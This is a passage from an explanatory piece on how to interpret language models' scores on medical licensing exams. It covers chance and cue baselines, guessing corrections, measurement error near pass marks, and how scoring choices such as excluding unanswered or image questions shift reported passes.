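D'addario also describes every question as having five options, which would make the chance baseline 20 percent. The methods section gives 21.89 percent as the baseline for the "most common answer". This probably means the score from always choosing the letter that appears most often in the answer key. That letter would have to be the answer to about 1,233 of the 5,632 questions.

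The number of options per question is uncertain too. The Revalida, the Brazilian licensing examination for doctors with foreign degrees, supplied 1,777 of the questions. Inep (2025), the government institute responsible for it, printed four options per question in the first exam paper of 2025. If all the Revalida questions had four options and all the others had five, the chance baseline would be 21.6 percent. So a calculation based on guessing and one based on the answer key give nearly the same number, and a reader who sees only "21.9 percent" can't tell which was used.

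Whether the baseline is 20 or 22 percent matters little for GPT-4.1, which scored 86.6 percent, but it matters more for the lowest-scoring models.

### How lucky a guesser can be

A guesser seldom scores exactly the baseline. The spread of scores is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. For random guesses, each item adds p(1 − p) to the square of the standard deviation, where p is the chance of guessing it right. On the 200-item paper, the 76 four-option items add 0.1875 each and the 124 five-option items add 0.16 each, for a total of 34.1. The standard deviation is the square root of that total, 5.8 items, or 2.9 percentage points.

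About two thirds of guessers would therefore score between 19 and 25 percent, and roughly one in 200 would reach 30 percent. A score of 30 percent is fairly good evidence that the candidate was not guessing blindly. A typical pass mark of 60 percent is 13 standard deviations above the baseline, too far for anyone to reach by guessing.

Scores from guessing vary less on longer papers. With D'addario's 5,632 questions, their standard deviation is only about half a point. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1b, scored 28.4 percent, which D'addario describes as not substantially better than chance. The model did know very little, but its score was about twelve standard deviations above 21.9 percent, so luck can't explain the difference.

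Some researchers estimate the baseline by having a program guess once, so the baseline depends partly on luck. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019), in *HEAD-QA*, did this with questions from Spanish specialist-training examinations, some with four options and some with five. The program got 22.0 percent of the 1,149 medicine questions right. According to the paper's counts, 455 of those questions came from the five-option years, so the formula gives 23.0 percent, which means the program was slightly unlucky. When the number of options is known, researchers can easily calculate the exact baseline.

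### From a score to a share of known answers

The baseline also allows an estimate of how many answers a candidate really knew. Suppose that for every item the candidate either knows the answer or has no idea and guesses. If K is the share known and c the chance baseline, the expected score is

score = K + (1 − K) × c

and rearranging gives

K = (score − c) / (1 − c)

With a baseline of 21.9 percent, a score of 60 percent gives K, the share of answers the candidate knew, as (0.60 − 0.219) / 0.781 = 0.49. On the 200-item paper, a candidate with this score knew about 98 answers, guessed the other 102 and got about 22 of those right, for a total of 120. So a candidate who just reaches a 60 percent pass mark may know the answers to slightly less than half of the questions.

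| Score | Known, if c = 20% | Known, if c = 21.9% | Known, if c = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% | 10% | 7% |
| 40% | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| 75% | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 87% | 87% |

The choice of baseline matters most for low scores. Lowering the baseline from 25 to 20 percent nearly doubles the estimate for a score of 30 percent but hardly changes it for a score of 90 percent.

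The net score of Spain's MIR exam includes this correction by deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer. A candidate with 120 right and 80 wrong answers has a net score of 93.3 out of 200, or 46.7 percent, which is what the formula gives for a score of 60 percent on a four-option exam. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues report that, on this measure, Qwen3-8B's score of 62 percent across eight exam papers becomes 49 percent.

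The estimate assumes that candidates either know an answer or have no idea, but most have partial knowledge. A candidate who can always rule out two of the four options but can never choose between the remaining two will get about half the items right. The formula will then estimate that they know a third of the answers, although they are not certain of any.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) calls the marks a model gains by picking the least implausible option "elimination credit". It proposes measuring this credit as the drop in the model's score when the options from several questions are put into one pool. With five four-option questions, the model has to find each answer among 20 options, so the chance of guessing one falls from 25 percent to 5 percent. A model that recognises the answer loses nothing, provided no other option in the pool also answers the question, but a model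 that was eliminating poor options now faces plausible answers to other questions.

The formula overestimates what someone knows when they can rule out some options, and can underestimate it when good distractors draw them to a wrong answer. A student who has learned that pulmonary fibrosis causes clubbed fingertips, but not that lung cancer does so more suddenly, may get the Spanish item about the former smoker wrong every time. On a whole paper of such items, the student would score zero, below the quarter expected from guessing, and the formula would give a negative share of known answers.

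Models can also fall below chance for more ordinary reasons, such as favoring one answer option. *JMed48k* (2026), a study of models on Japanese licensing examinations, reports that five medical models scored at or below a 20.4 percent baseline on questions that depend on an image. One of them chose option A 17 percentage points more often than it was the correct answer, and the researchers attribute a substantial part of its low score to this bias.

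Some models refuse to answer certain questions, write an explanation without choosing an option, or name a letter that isn't on the list. *PeruMedQA* (Carrillo-Larco, Lovón Melgarejo and colleagues, 2025) tested ten medical models on 8,380 questions from Peru's examinations for entry to specialist training, and left such answers out when calculating the percentages. Meditron-7b failed to give a valid answer to 66 percent of the questions. On the pathology papers, 46 of its 231 valid answers were right, or 20 percent, which is what blind guessing would give with five options. But it got under 8 percent of all 600 pathology questions right, and a human candidate who left the same questions blank would get that lower score. Leaving out unanswered questions would especially raise the score of a model that declines mostly the hard ones.

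### What a system can score without medical knowledge

The chance baseline is the score expected from picking answers at random. A system that knows no medicine can still pick up hints from the answer key or the wording of the options. The score it can get from such hints alone is the cue baseline, which is often higher than chance.

The simplest hint is the position of the right answer. Mariya counted the positions in 2,816 single-answer MedMCQA questions. The answer was A in 33.7 percent of them, B in 26.1 percent, C in 21.9 percent and D in 18.3 percent. Always choosing A would therefore score 33.7 percent, almost nine points above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. (The figure for C matches the baseline in this section's title only by coincidence.) Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a small model built for Arabic, scored 36.9 percent on these questions, 12 points above chance but only 3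 above always choosing A. Jais chose C for about half the questions, so it wasn't following that rule, but its medical knowledge added very little to the score the rule would get.

A test-taker who chose A whenever they didn't know the answer would also distort the estimate of known answers. A score of 60 percent means they knew 47 percent of the answers if the formula assumes that 25 percent of guesses are right, but 40 percent if it assumes 33.7 percent.

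Balancing the answer key removes this hint. In MedAraBench, A, B, C and D are each correct for about 24 percent of questions, so always picking the same letter does not do much better than chance.

Asking each question several times is a less reliable way to correct for guessing. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), a study of models on medical physics questions, gave credit only when a model answered correctly in all five attempts. If each guess is independent, the chance of guessing a four-option question right five times is (1/4)⁵, or just under 0.1 percent. But a model with a fixed preference for A will guess A all five times and get credit whenever A is right.

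The length of an option can also hint at whether it is correct. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez tested always picking the longest option, on the theory that examiners need more words to make the right answer fully correct. This rule scored 28.1 percent across six health professions, about five points above the calculated baseline, but 24.9 percent on the medicine questions, only two points above.

Mantha's study tested a different hint, the popularity of an answer. Names of drugs and organs recur often in MedMCQA, and the 134,416 questions that Mantha used for training have only 65,649 different right answers. Mantha's "question-blind" baseline ignores the question and picks the option that was most often correct in the training questions. It scored 28.09 percent, against a chance baseline of 25.04 percent. The difference is small, but it is more than four standard deviations, so it isn't luck.

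Mantha studied a way of answering questions with a language model that takes little compute. The model turns the question and each option into a list of numbers, two small trained components compare them, and the system picks the closest option. The trained systems scored between 33 and 46 percent. To check that they were using the question, Mantha paired each question with another question's options and scored the systems again, in 44 runs on a separate validation set. The scores fell to between 22.7 and 26.7 percent, averaging 24.2. Systems that simply favoured popular answers should have kept some of their advantage, because a popular answer stays popular whichever question it is paired with.

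The shuffled-question control shows that a system uses the question, but a system can do that with little medical knowledge. The largest of Mantha's language models, Qwen3-8B, scored 34 percent before any training of the added components, just by choosing the option whose numbers were closest to the question's. *Counting Clues* (2025) used a simple probabilistic method based on counts from a large collection of text. The method scored 52.7 percent on 639 MedMCQA questions asking for the most likely diagnosis, close to the 54.9 percent of OLMo Instruct 7B, a small language model.

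| Method | Uses the question? | Chance baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer in training (Mantha) | No | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Longest option (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez) | No | 23.0% | 28.1% |
| Always A (Mariya) | No | 25.0% | 33.7% |
| Closest option, untrained Qwen3-8B (Mantha) | Yes | 25.0% | 34.0% |
| Text counts, diagnosis questions only (*Counting Clues*) | Yes | 25.0% | 52.7% |

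Whether the last method lacks medical knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. Knowing that a symptom tends to appear in the same texts as a disease is knowledge of a sort, and students learn a good deal of it. But if counting which words appear together is enough to answer more than half the questions on a diagnosis paper, a language model that scores 55 percent on it hasn't shown much beyond a grasp of which words go together. Comparing the two scores with the 25 percent baseline hides this, because both look like solid achievements.

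### A fifth option that is never right

PeruMedQA shows how easily a chance baseline can be wrong. Peru's examinations offered five options per question in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022, and four from 2023 to 2025. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues added "none of the above" to all the four-option questions so that every question would be equally open to guessing, reasoning that this lowers the chance of a right guess from 1/4 to 1/5.

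Adding a fifth option to these questions lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 25 to 20 percent only for someone who picks among all five at random. The right answer was already among the original four, so anyone who ignores the added option still has a 25 percent chance.

The original baseline can be calculated from the number of questions each year. The older, five-option papers had 1,100 questions in 2018, 1,100 in 2019, 980 in 2020 and 1,200 in 2022, a total of 4,380. The newer, four-option papers had 1,300, 1,300 and 1,400, a total of 4,000. Someone guessing at random could expect 876 right answers on the five-option papers and 1,000 on the four-option papers, or 1,876 out of 8,380, which is 22.4 percent. After the change the nominal baseline is 20 percent, but a test-taker who guesses and never picks the extra option can still expect to score 22.4 percent.

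The extra option also changes what the questions measure. A model that is unsure may choose "none of the above" and lose marks it would have earned on the original paper, unless it has learned to distrust that option. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues trained a small model further on the exam papers up to 2024 and tested it on those of 2025. The earlier papers included 2,600 questions from 2023 and 2024 where the added option was always wrong, so the model could have learned to avoid it. This may explain some of its improvement on the 2025 papers, but the study doesn't show how much.

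The researchers acknowledge that changing the questions rules out a direct comparison with human candidates' grades. They could have avoided this problem by keeping the original questions and reporting a chance baseline of 22.4 percent.

### When a wrong answer costs marks

So far each right answer has counted for one mark and each wrong one for nothing. Other marking rules change what a guesser scores. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) calculates the chance baseline for Vietnam's school examinations, which mix several kinds of question. The baseline ranges from 19.75 percent of the marks in mathematics, where a guesser scores nothing on a large part of the exam, to 27.25 percent in subjects without that part.

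Scoring rules also affect whether guessing is worthwhile. Portugal's entrance examination for specialist training has 150 five-option questions and no penalty for wrong answers, according to *ChatGPT's Performance on Portuguese Medical Examination Questions*. A candidate there should answer every question, and guessing blindly on all of them would earn 30 marks on average.

Under the MIR's +3, −1 and 0 marking, a candidate who has a probability p of being right gains on average, by answering,

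3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

This is more than zero when p is greater than 1/4, so 1/4 is the break-even point, and below it, it is better to leave the question blank. More generally, if a right answer earns a points and a wrong one loses b, the break-even point is b / (a + b).

The number of options is not part of this rule, but it determines a blind guesser's average score. With four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time and gains nothing on average. Until the 2014 examination the MIR had five options, as Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues note, and a guess lost a fifth of a point on average. A candidate who guessed all 225 questions on one of those papers would have lost about 45 points on average, while one who could rule out an option on each question would have broken even.

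On a four-option paper, a candidate's probabilities for the options must add up to 1, so the most likely option has a probability of at least 1/4. A correct answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one, so by the candidate's own estimate, choosing that option never loses points on average. Candidates still leave blanks, sometimes for good reason. A blind guess is wrong three-quarters of the time, and a run of bad luck can lower someone's place in the ranking. A candidate's estimates can also be wrong. Someone who keeps falling for distractors may be right less than a quarter of the time on the items they feel unsure about.

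Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues faced the same difficulty with models, since a model's top option always has a stated probability of at least 1/4. They therefore estimated the real chance of a right answer from each model's record on other exam papers. For all four models, this chance was above the break-even point even for the least confident answers, so leaving questions blank would never have raised their expected scores.

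The researchers conclude that the MIR's penalty is too mild to reward a model for declining to answer when it is unsure. In a clinic, a wrong recommendation can do far more harm than a right one does good. If the harm were nine times the benefit, the break-even point would be 9 / (1 + 9), or 90 percent, and a model should pass the question to a doctor whenever its confidence is lower. An answer with a 40 percent chance of being right earns 0.6 of a point on average in the MIR, but acting on it in that clinic would do more harm than good on average.

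## How much a score close to the pass mark can show

Luck affects the scores of candidates who know medicine, not just those who guess. A paper of 120 or 200 items covers a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, and someone who has revised the right topics will do better on it than on an equally hard paper about other topics. Measurement theorists define a candidate's true score as the average they would get over many equivalent papers if they learned and forgot nothing in between. "Long-run score" would be a better name, because a candidate can average 70 percent on papers that test the wrong things.

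The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between the score on one paper and the long-run score. Examiners can't make anyone sit hundreds of papers, so they estimate it from a single sitting:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores. Reliability ranges from 0, when noise accounts for all the differences between their scores, to 1, when noise accounts for none.

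### A Polish paper as an example

Poland's spring 2025 specialist examination in paediatric surgery had 120 items and a pass mark of 72. According to official statistics reproduced in *Assessment of the Efficacy of the Google Gemini 2.5 Pro Model* (Boczkowski, Dolata and colleagues, 2025), the average score was 93.9, the standard deviation 10.11 and the reliability 0.868.

The reliability figure is a KR-20, which compares the real spread of scores with the spread that unrelated items would produce:

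KR-20 = n / (n − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / SD²)

Here n is the number of items and p is the share of candidates who got a given item right. If success on one item were unrelated to success on another, SD² would equal the sum Σp(1 − p) and KR-20 would be zero. The sum, calculated from the published figures, was about 14, so unrelated items would have given a standard deviation of a little under 4. The actual standard deviation was 10, which means that some candidates were consistently better than others.

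The standard error is 10.11 × √0.132, or about 3.7 items. About 95 percent of the time, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 items, of the candidate's long-run score. A candidate who got 72 could plausibly have a long-run score from about 65 to 79, or 54 to 66 percent of the items.

Only 19 people sat this paper, however, and one of them scored 63, far below the rest. Without that person, the standard deviation would drop to about 7 and the reliability to about 0.73, although the questions would be the same. The standard error depends less on who sits the paper. In obstetrics and gynaecology, where 111 candidates sat a paper of the same length, it works out at 3.9 items from the figures in *The Effectiveness of the Multimodal Language Model, Google Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Wielochowska, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025).

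In *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality* (2010), Tighe, McManus and colleagues simulated 10,000 candidates taking an examination with a reliability of 0.897. When only those who had passed took it again, the reliability fell to 0.704, but the standard error rose only from 3.07 to 3.18 percentage points. In the real British membership examinations, the second written paper also had a lower reliability than the first, because only people who had passed the first could sit it, but its standard error was smaller.

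The range of 65 to 79 also doesn't account for how the rest of the group scored. Most of the paediatric surgeons scored in the nineties or above, so one who got 72 had probably scored below their usual level. A standard correction moves the estimate towards the group's average, to about 75, with a range of 68 to 82. Nobody can correct a language model's score in the same way, because the model isn't one of the doctors who trained for the paper.

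### The same candidate, a second time

USMLE's *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026), a sample of the report American candidates receive, shows a score of 219, one point above the pass mark, and the result PASS. It also gives a range of 211 to 227, within which the candidate's score would fall two thirds of the time on a retest with different items. Much of that range is below the pass mark. The range extends 8 points either way, although USMLE (2024) puts the standard error of measurement at only about 5, because a retest is harder to predict than a long-run score when both the first score and the second contain error.

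The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which co-sponsors the USMLE, sells practice examinations and publishes the chance of passing Step 2 for each practice score, if the candidate takes it within a week. In NBME's *Updated Probabilities of Passing USMLE Step 2 CK* (2025), the chance is 10 percent for a practice score of 170, 50 percent for 194 and 90 percent for 217. Although the result is only a pass or a fail, the chance of passing rises gradually over almost 50 points.

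Decision consistency is the share of candidates who would get the same result on an equivalent paper. Decision accuracy is the share whose result matches the one their long-run score deserves. The Medical Council of Canada's *MCCQE Part I Annual Technical Report 2024* estimates both for its three sittings, when the pass mark was 226:

| | April | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 243.2 | 230.5 | 221.2 |
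| Decision consistency | 92% | 89% | 89% |
| Decision accuracy | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| Passed but should have failed | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Failed but should have passed | 3% | 4% | 4% |

The examination was about equally precise each time, with a reliability of 0.93. Pass/fail decisions were probably less consistent in August and October because more candidates scored close to the pass mark. Even in April, the rates imply that around 80 of the 4,040 candidates passed when they should have failed, and around 120 failed when they should have passed.

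These percentages include people so far above or below the mark that luck would not change their result. Consistency is much lower close to the mark. A candidate whose long-run score is exactly at the mark passes about half the time, so two sittings give the same result only about half the time. In the simulation by Tighe and colleagues, with a pass mark of 60 percent, 1,565 candidates passed the first sitting and 458 of them (29 percent) failed the second.

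Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose 72 is the right standard for the Polish paper. A candidate with a long-run score of 68 then has about a 17 percent chance of passing undeservedly, and one with a long-run score of 76 has about an 11 percent chance of failing undeservedly. If the examiners raised the mark to 76, the first candidate's chance of passing would drop to 2 percent, but the second's chance of failing would rise to 45 percent.

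Whether an unfair fail or a false pass is worse depends on the candidate. An unfair fail may set a student back by months or a year, and medical schools such as the one in Dubai lower their pass marks a little to protect students from this. It does no harm to a model, because the developers can test it again the same day. A false pass is therefore the more serious mistake for a model, and anyone who relies on the result should want a score some distance above the pass mark.

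### Intervals for a model

Exam boards estimate the standard error from a whole group of candidates, but a researcher who tests one model has only one score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

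The standard error of a 61 percent score on 200 items is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 54 to 68 percent, so a model that scored 61 percent could well have a true accuracy below a 60 percent pass mark. On a 200-item paper, the whole interval is above 60 percent only if the model scores about 67 percent or more. It would take roughly 9,000 questions to show that a model scoring 61 percent is really above 60. Qwen3-8B scored 62 percent on eight Spanish papers with 1,552 questions in total, and its interval still begins just under 60.

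This formula usually gives a larger error than the exam boards' own method. For a score of 72 on the Polish paper, it gives an error of 5.4 items instead of 3.7, partly because it allows for the next paper being easier or harder. Boards that equate their papers remove most of that variation, but a researcher with only a raw percentage cannot. The interval can still be too narrow if several items describe the same patient, because a model that misreads the case may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for grouped questions tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

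The table gives the chances of reaching 60 percent on 200-item papers for models with different long-run rates.

| Long-run rate | Passes one paper | Passes at least one of five | Passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9% | 37% | under 1% |
| 58% | 31% | 84% | under 1% |
| 60% | 53% | 98% | 4% |
| 62% | 74% | over 99% | 23% |
| 65% | 94% | over 99% | 73% |

A model whose true score is two points below the pass mark passes a single paper about three times in ten. If its developers test it on five independent papers and announce the best result, they can announce a pass 84 percent of the time. A stricter measure, common in tests of AI agents, is how often a system succeeds in every one of several attempts. Even a model whose true score is 65 percent, five points above the mark, would fail at least one of the five papers about a quarter of the time.

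### Repeated runs and the best run

Researchers more often run a model several times on the same paper, which gives them less new information. Miller divides the uncertainty into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's randomness, since most models can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging over several runs shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Five runs would then narrow an interval of plus or minus 7 points to about plus or minus 5, and no number of runs would bring it below 4.

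A model's temperature setting controls how much its answers vary, and researchers sometimes set it to zero to get the same answer every time. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce the error. At zero the model always picks its likeliest answer. If it used to get a question right 60 percent of the time, it now always gets it right. If it used to get a question right 40 percent of the time and another option was likelier, it now always gets it wrong. Repeated runs no longer vary, but the score depends just as much on which questions the exam contains. Settings meant to fix the answers don't always work, either. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites studies that found accuracy still varied, partly because of rounding differences when a computer handles requests in batches of different sizes.

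Recent models are fairly steady from run to run. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested them repeatedly on questions about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of models built for Arabic, almost 90 percent of results varied by less than a point, but on a test of only 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1. A model that scores 61 percent five times in a row on a 200-question exam answers those questions consistently, but the interval for its score on other questions may still run from 54 to 68 percent.

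Reporting the best run biases the score upward, in addition to the uncertainty. The best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean of all possible runs. That is less than a point for the steady models but nearly four points for a model with a standard deviation of 3.1. Trying several prompts and keeping the one that scores highest has a similar effect, since part of its advantage will be luck with that set of questions. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one exam paper and reporting the score on another.

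A model that scores near the pass mark can pass on one run and fail on another. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), all NBME staff, gave ChatGPT 3.5 the published sample questions three times. On the 137 items for Step 3 it scored 59.1, 58.4 and 63.5 percent against a pass mark of about 60, so it failed twice and passed once. Its best and worst runs differed by seven questions. Across all three Steps, it answered 20 percent of the items correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. The Step 3 samples were also easier than the real examination, and Yaneva and colleagues thought that at least two of the three runs would have fallen below the mark on a real paper.

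Scoring choices can change a result more than chance does. An earlier study by Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT scored 55.1 percent on the Step 1 samples when they left out answers that didn't clearly pick an option. With those answers counted as wrong, as they would be for a student, the score was 36.1 percent. Gilson and colleagues, who apparently used the same public questions, got 64.4 percent. A confidence interval doesn't account for these differences, because it is calculated as if everyone agreed on what counts as a right answer.

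### What the total hides

Most medical examinations are compensatory, so strength in one subject can make up for weakness in another. The NBME's first examination, in 1916, covered ten subjects and required 75 percent overall, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's *A peek inside the USMLE sausage factory*. If the subjects counted equally, a candidate could have scored zero in one and passed with 84 percent in each of the others.

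Someone can also pass a modern paper while getting every question on one subject wrong. Between 3 and 7 percent of the items on Step 2 concern pregnancy and childbirth. If they make up 5 percent of a paper, someone who gets all of them wrong and 65 percent of the other items right still scores about 62 percent, which would typically be enough to pass. A score of 60 percent doesn't show whether the errors were spread thinly over rare diseases or concentrated in the recognition of emergencies.

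Yaneva and colleagues found a gap like this in ChatGPT's results. It correctly answered 32 percent of the items on practice-based learning, which covers statistics, epidemiology and research ethics, and 67 percent of the others. Only 25 of the 377 items were in this category, so the weakness barely showed in the overall score. That score would have risen by little more than two points if ChatGPT had done as well on these items as on the rest.

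Candidates' score reports break results down by subject. The USMLE report rates performance in each area as lower than, about the same as or higher than the candidate's performance on the whole examination. For someone who scored 219, "same" means about as weak in that area as overall. In Canada, only the total score decides who passes, and the Medical Council of Canada provides subject scores solely as feedback because they are based on fewer items and are less precise.

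The council reasonably defends the single total by treating the examination as measuring mainly one thing. Candidates who do well in one area tend to do well in the others, with correlations between areas of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But these candidates all had to study every subject at medical school, so the correlations are not evidence about a language model, which may have read a lot about one subject and little about another.

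Minimum marks for each section are a partial remedy. Korea requires 40 percent in every subject, and Japan limits how many dangerous options a candidate may choose. But when a section has few questions, chance has a large effect on who passes. With a minimum of 40 percent on a 20-question section, a candidate who would answer half of such questions correctly in the long run has a 13 percent chance of failing, and one who would answer 35 percent correctly has a 40 percent chance of passing. Longer sections would reduce both errors but lengthen the examination.

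### The weakest acceptable candidate

A panel sets the pass mark by picturing someone who only just deserves to pass, so a score at the mark matches the weakest candidate the panel would accept. Most real candidates do much better. On Step 2, first-time candidates from American and Canadian medical schools average 250 with a standard deviation of 15, so the pass mark of 218 is about two standard deviations below their average. According to USMLE's percentile table, between 2 and 4 percent of these candidates scored below 218 from 2021 to 2024. In the Polish paediatric surgery exam, the average was 22 items above the mark, and only one of the 19 candidates failed.

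A headline that says a model "performs at the level of a doctor" because it scored 60 percent compares it with the bottom few percent of new graduates or new specialists. Calling the model better or worse than average would require the average score on the same questions and a sizeable gap between the two scores. USMLE advises that two Step 2 scores probably reflect a real difference in proficiency only if they are at least two standard errors of difference apart, which is about 16 points.

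Canadian graduates who sat the MCCQE Part I for the first time in April 2024 averaged 258, nearly four standard errors above the pass mark of 226. A graduate with that score would pass almost any version of the exam, while a model whose long-run score is at the pass mark would fail about half the versions.

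## Models scored against official pass marks

Before researchers can report that a model passed a real examination paper, they have to decide which questions to include, what to do about questions the model can't answer, which pass mark to apply, and what to call a model that passes some papers and fails others. These choices matter little for a model that gets 95 percent right, but any of them can turn a fail into a pass for a model near the pass mark.

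### Radiologists who failed the mock papers

British radiologists have to pass the examination for the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR) before they can finish training and work as consultants. The rapid reporting part gives candidates 35 minutes to interpret 30 X-rays, about half of them normal. They need to get 27 right, or 90 percent, to pass.

Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave ten mock papers of this kind to a computer program and to 26 radiologists who had passed the real examination within the previous year. The program, Smarturgences, is a commercial product from the French company Milvue that looks for seven kinds of abnormality, such as fractures and collapsed lungs, on X-rays of the chest, limbs and joints. It isn't a language model. It cannot read X-rays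 of the skull, spine or abdomen, and 41 of the 300 images were of kinds it couldn't read.

The researchers scored those 41 images in four ways.

| Treatment of the unreadable images | Right answers | Papers passed out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 2 |
| All counted as answered "normal" | 232 of 300 (77.3%) | 1 |
| All counted as answered "abnormal" | 221 of 300 (73.7%) | 1 |
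| All counted as wrong | 206 of 300 (68.7%) | 0 |

The study's text reports no passes under the third method, but by its own figures the program scored 29 out of 30 on the eighth paper. That method is generous because it credits the program with naming the right abnormality on images it couldn't read. The fourth method is how the college would mark a human candidate who left the answers blank.

The radiologists averaged 85 percent and passed an average of four of the ten papers. The best passed nine, three passed only one, and there was one paper that nobody passed. All 26 had recently passed the real examination. The most likely explanation is that the mock papers were too hard for a pass mark of 27. The college had refused to release old papers, so the lead author supplied papers she had written for trainees' revision, and the radiologists rated each one harder than the real examination.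 The college also moderates its results and can change the pass mark for an unusually hard paper, but the researchers kept it fixed.

The program passed only two exams out of ten, but its performance was weak rather than hopeless compared with the radiologists'. On the images it could read, it got 79.5 percent right and they got 84.8 percent, which put it 26th out of 27. Most of the gap came from false alarms, since it marked about a quarter of the normal X-rays as abnormal and the radiologists marked only about an eighth.

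### Most papers, but no orthodontics

The Polish study used 297 official specialist papers with an official pass mark of 72 correct answers out of 120. GPT-3.5 passed none, an earlier version of GPT-4 passed 184 (62 percent), and a later version passed 222.

GPT-4 passed most of the Polish examinations, but its results varied widely between specialties. Among specialties with at least four exam papers, Pokrywka and colleagues found eight in which the earlier version failed every paper. Six were in dentistry or jaw surgery, and the others were occupational medicine and balneology (treatment with baths and mineral waters). The later version scored 34 and 38 percent on the two orthodontics papers from 2018. The researchers suspect that the models had seen less text about these fields in training, not that the fields are harder.

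Many of the passes and fails were narrow. On the five diabetology papers from spring 2018 to spring 2020, the later version got 75, 72, 63, 72 and 69 questions right. It passed three of the five, two of them with the minimum number of correct answers.

At least one of the fails looks like a data error. The three models scored 14, 18 and 16 percent on the autumn 2020 radiology paper, all below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. Both versions of GPT-4 had scored 74 percent on the previous radiology paper, half a year earlier. A gap in radiology knowledge is unlikely to explain such a drop, so the answer key or the extracted text was probably wrong.

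The later version's 38 extra passes are also in some doubt, because its training data may have included some of the questions. The Polish doctors' chamber published the papers in April 2023. The training data of GPT-3.5 and the earlier GPT-4 ended in September 2021, but the later GPT-4's ran to December 2023. Pokrywka and colleagues think it unlikely that the later version learned the answers, because the keys were in separate files inside zipped folders. They can't rule it out, though, so they based their comparison of specialties on the earlier version.

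### One pass out of fifty

The Polish researchers reported how many exam papers each model passed. *KokushiMD-10* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also counted passes on each exam paper, but its summary table lists a model as having passed if it passed at least one. The study used 50 Japanese licensing papers, five years' worth for each of ten professions including doctors, dentists, nurses and pharmacists. Twelve of the 33 models tested on text passed at least one paper, as did six of the 11 tested with images.

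Passing a single paper is a very low bar, because a model can fail the other 49 and still meet it. Each additional paper also gives a weak model another chance to pass by luck. Pass rates across all the papers are more informative. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, passed about 70 percent of them, and no model passed consistently.

Some of the failures probably have little to do with medical knowledge. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 11 out of about 500 points on the physicians' examination, and blind guessing would earn several times as much. Six other models scored zero on everything. Liu and colleagues told the models to reply only in a set format and marked strictly, so these models may have known some answers but written them in the wrong format.

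*JMed48k*, the larger collection of Japanese questions, uses a stricter count. It covers 55 examinations, from eleven professions over five years, and compares each model's score with the pass mark the health ministry announced for that examination that year. The table shows some of the 21 models.

| Model | Physicians' papers | Dentists' papers | Examinations passed out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
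| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 96.7% | 81.6% | 55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 96.3% | 82.6% | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 92.0% | 68.3% | 53 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 87.1% | 62.8% | 51 |
| Qwen3.5 VL 9B (Alibaba) | 76.1% | 49.6% | 39 |
| Lingshu 32B (medical) | 74.4% | 47.9% | 28 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 67.1% | 42.7% | 12 |
| Median official mark | 73.7% | 65.0% | |

All seven would simply have passed under the KokushiMD-10 definition, but the count out of 55 distinguishes a model that passes everything from one that passes about a fifth.

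### Questions left out

*JMed48k* also reports that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, passed all 55 examinations. But the model accepts only text, and about a fifth of the questions come with images. For all eleven professions, its reported scores on text and image questions combined are identical to its scores on the text questions alone, so it appears to have passed without answering the image questions.

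The effect is largest in dentistry, where 771 of the 1,763 questions have images. DeepSeek-R1 got 75.6 percent of the other 992 right, or about 750. If the image questions counted as wrong, as they would for a candidate who left them blank, its score would be 43 percent, far below the typical pass mark of 65. On the physicians' papers the same calculation gives 65 percent, against a typical pass mark of about 74. The model could recover some of those points by guessing from the text, but it would need many correct guesses to pass in dentistry.

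Korean results show the same effect in a model that can accept images. In *KorMedMCQA-V*, Choi, Bae and colleagues (2026) collected 1,534 image questions from the Korean medical licensing examination and tested 51 models on them. They also recombined image and text questions from 2022 and 2023 to approximate the real examinations, with image questions making up about half of each set.

MedGemma-27B is Google's medical version of Gemma-3-27B, one of the small models in the Spanish study. On the Korean questions it scored:

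| | Text questions | Image questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64.4% | 52.3% | 58.1% |
| 2023 | 61.3% | 57.7% | 59.5% |

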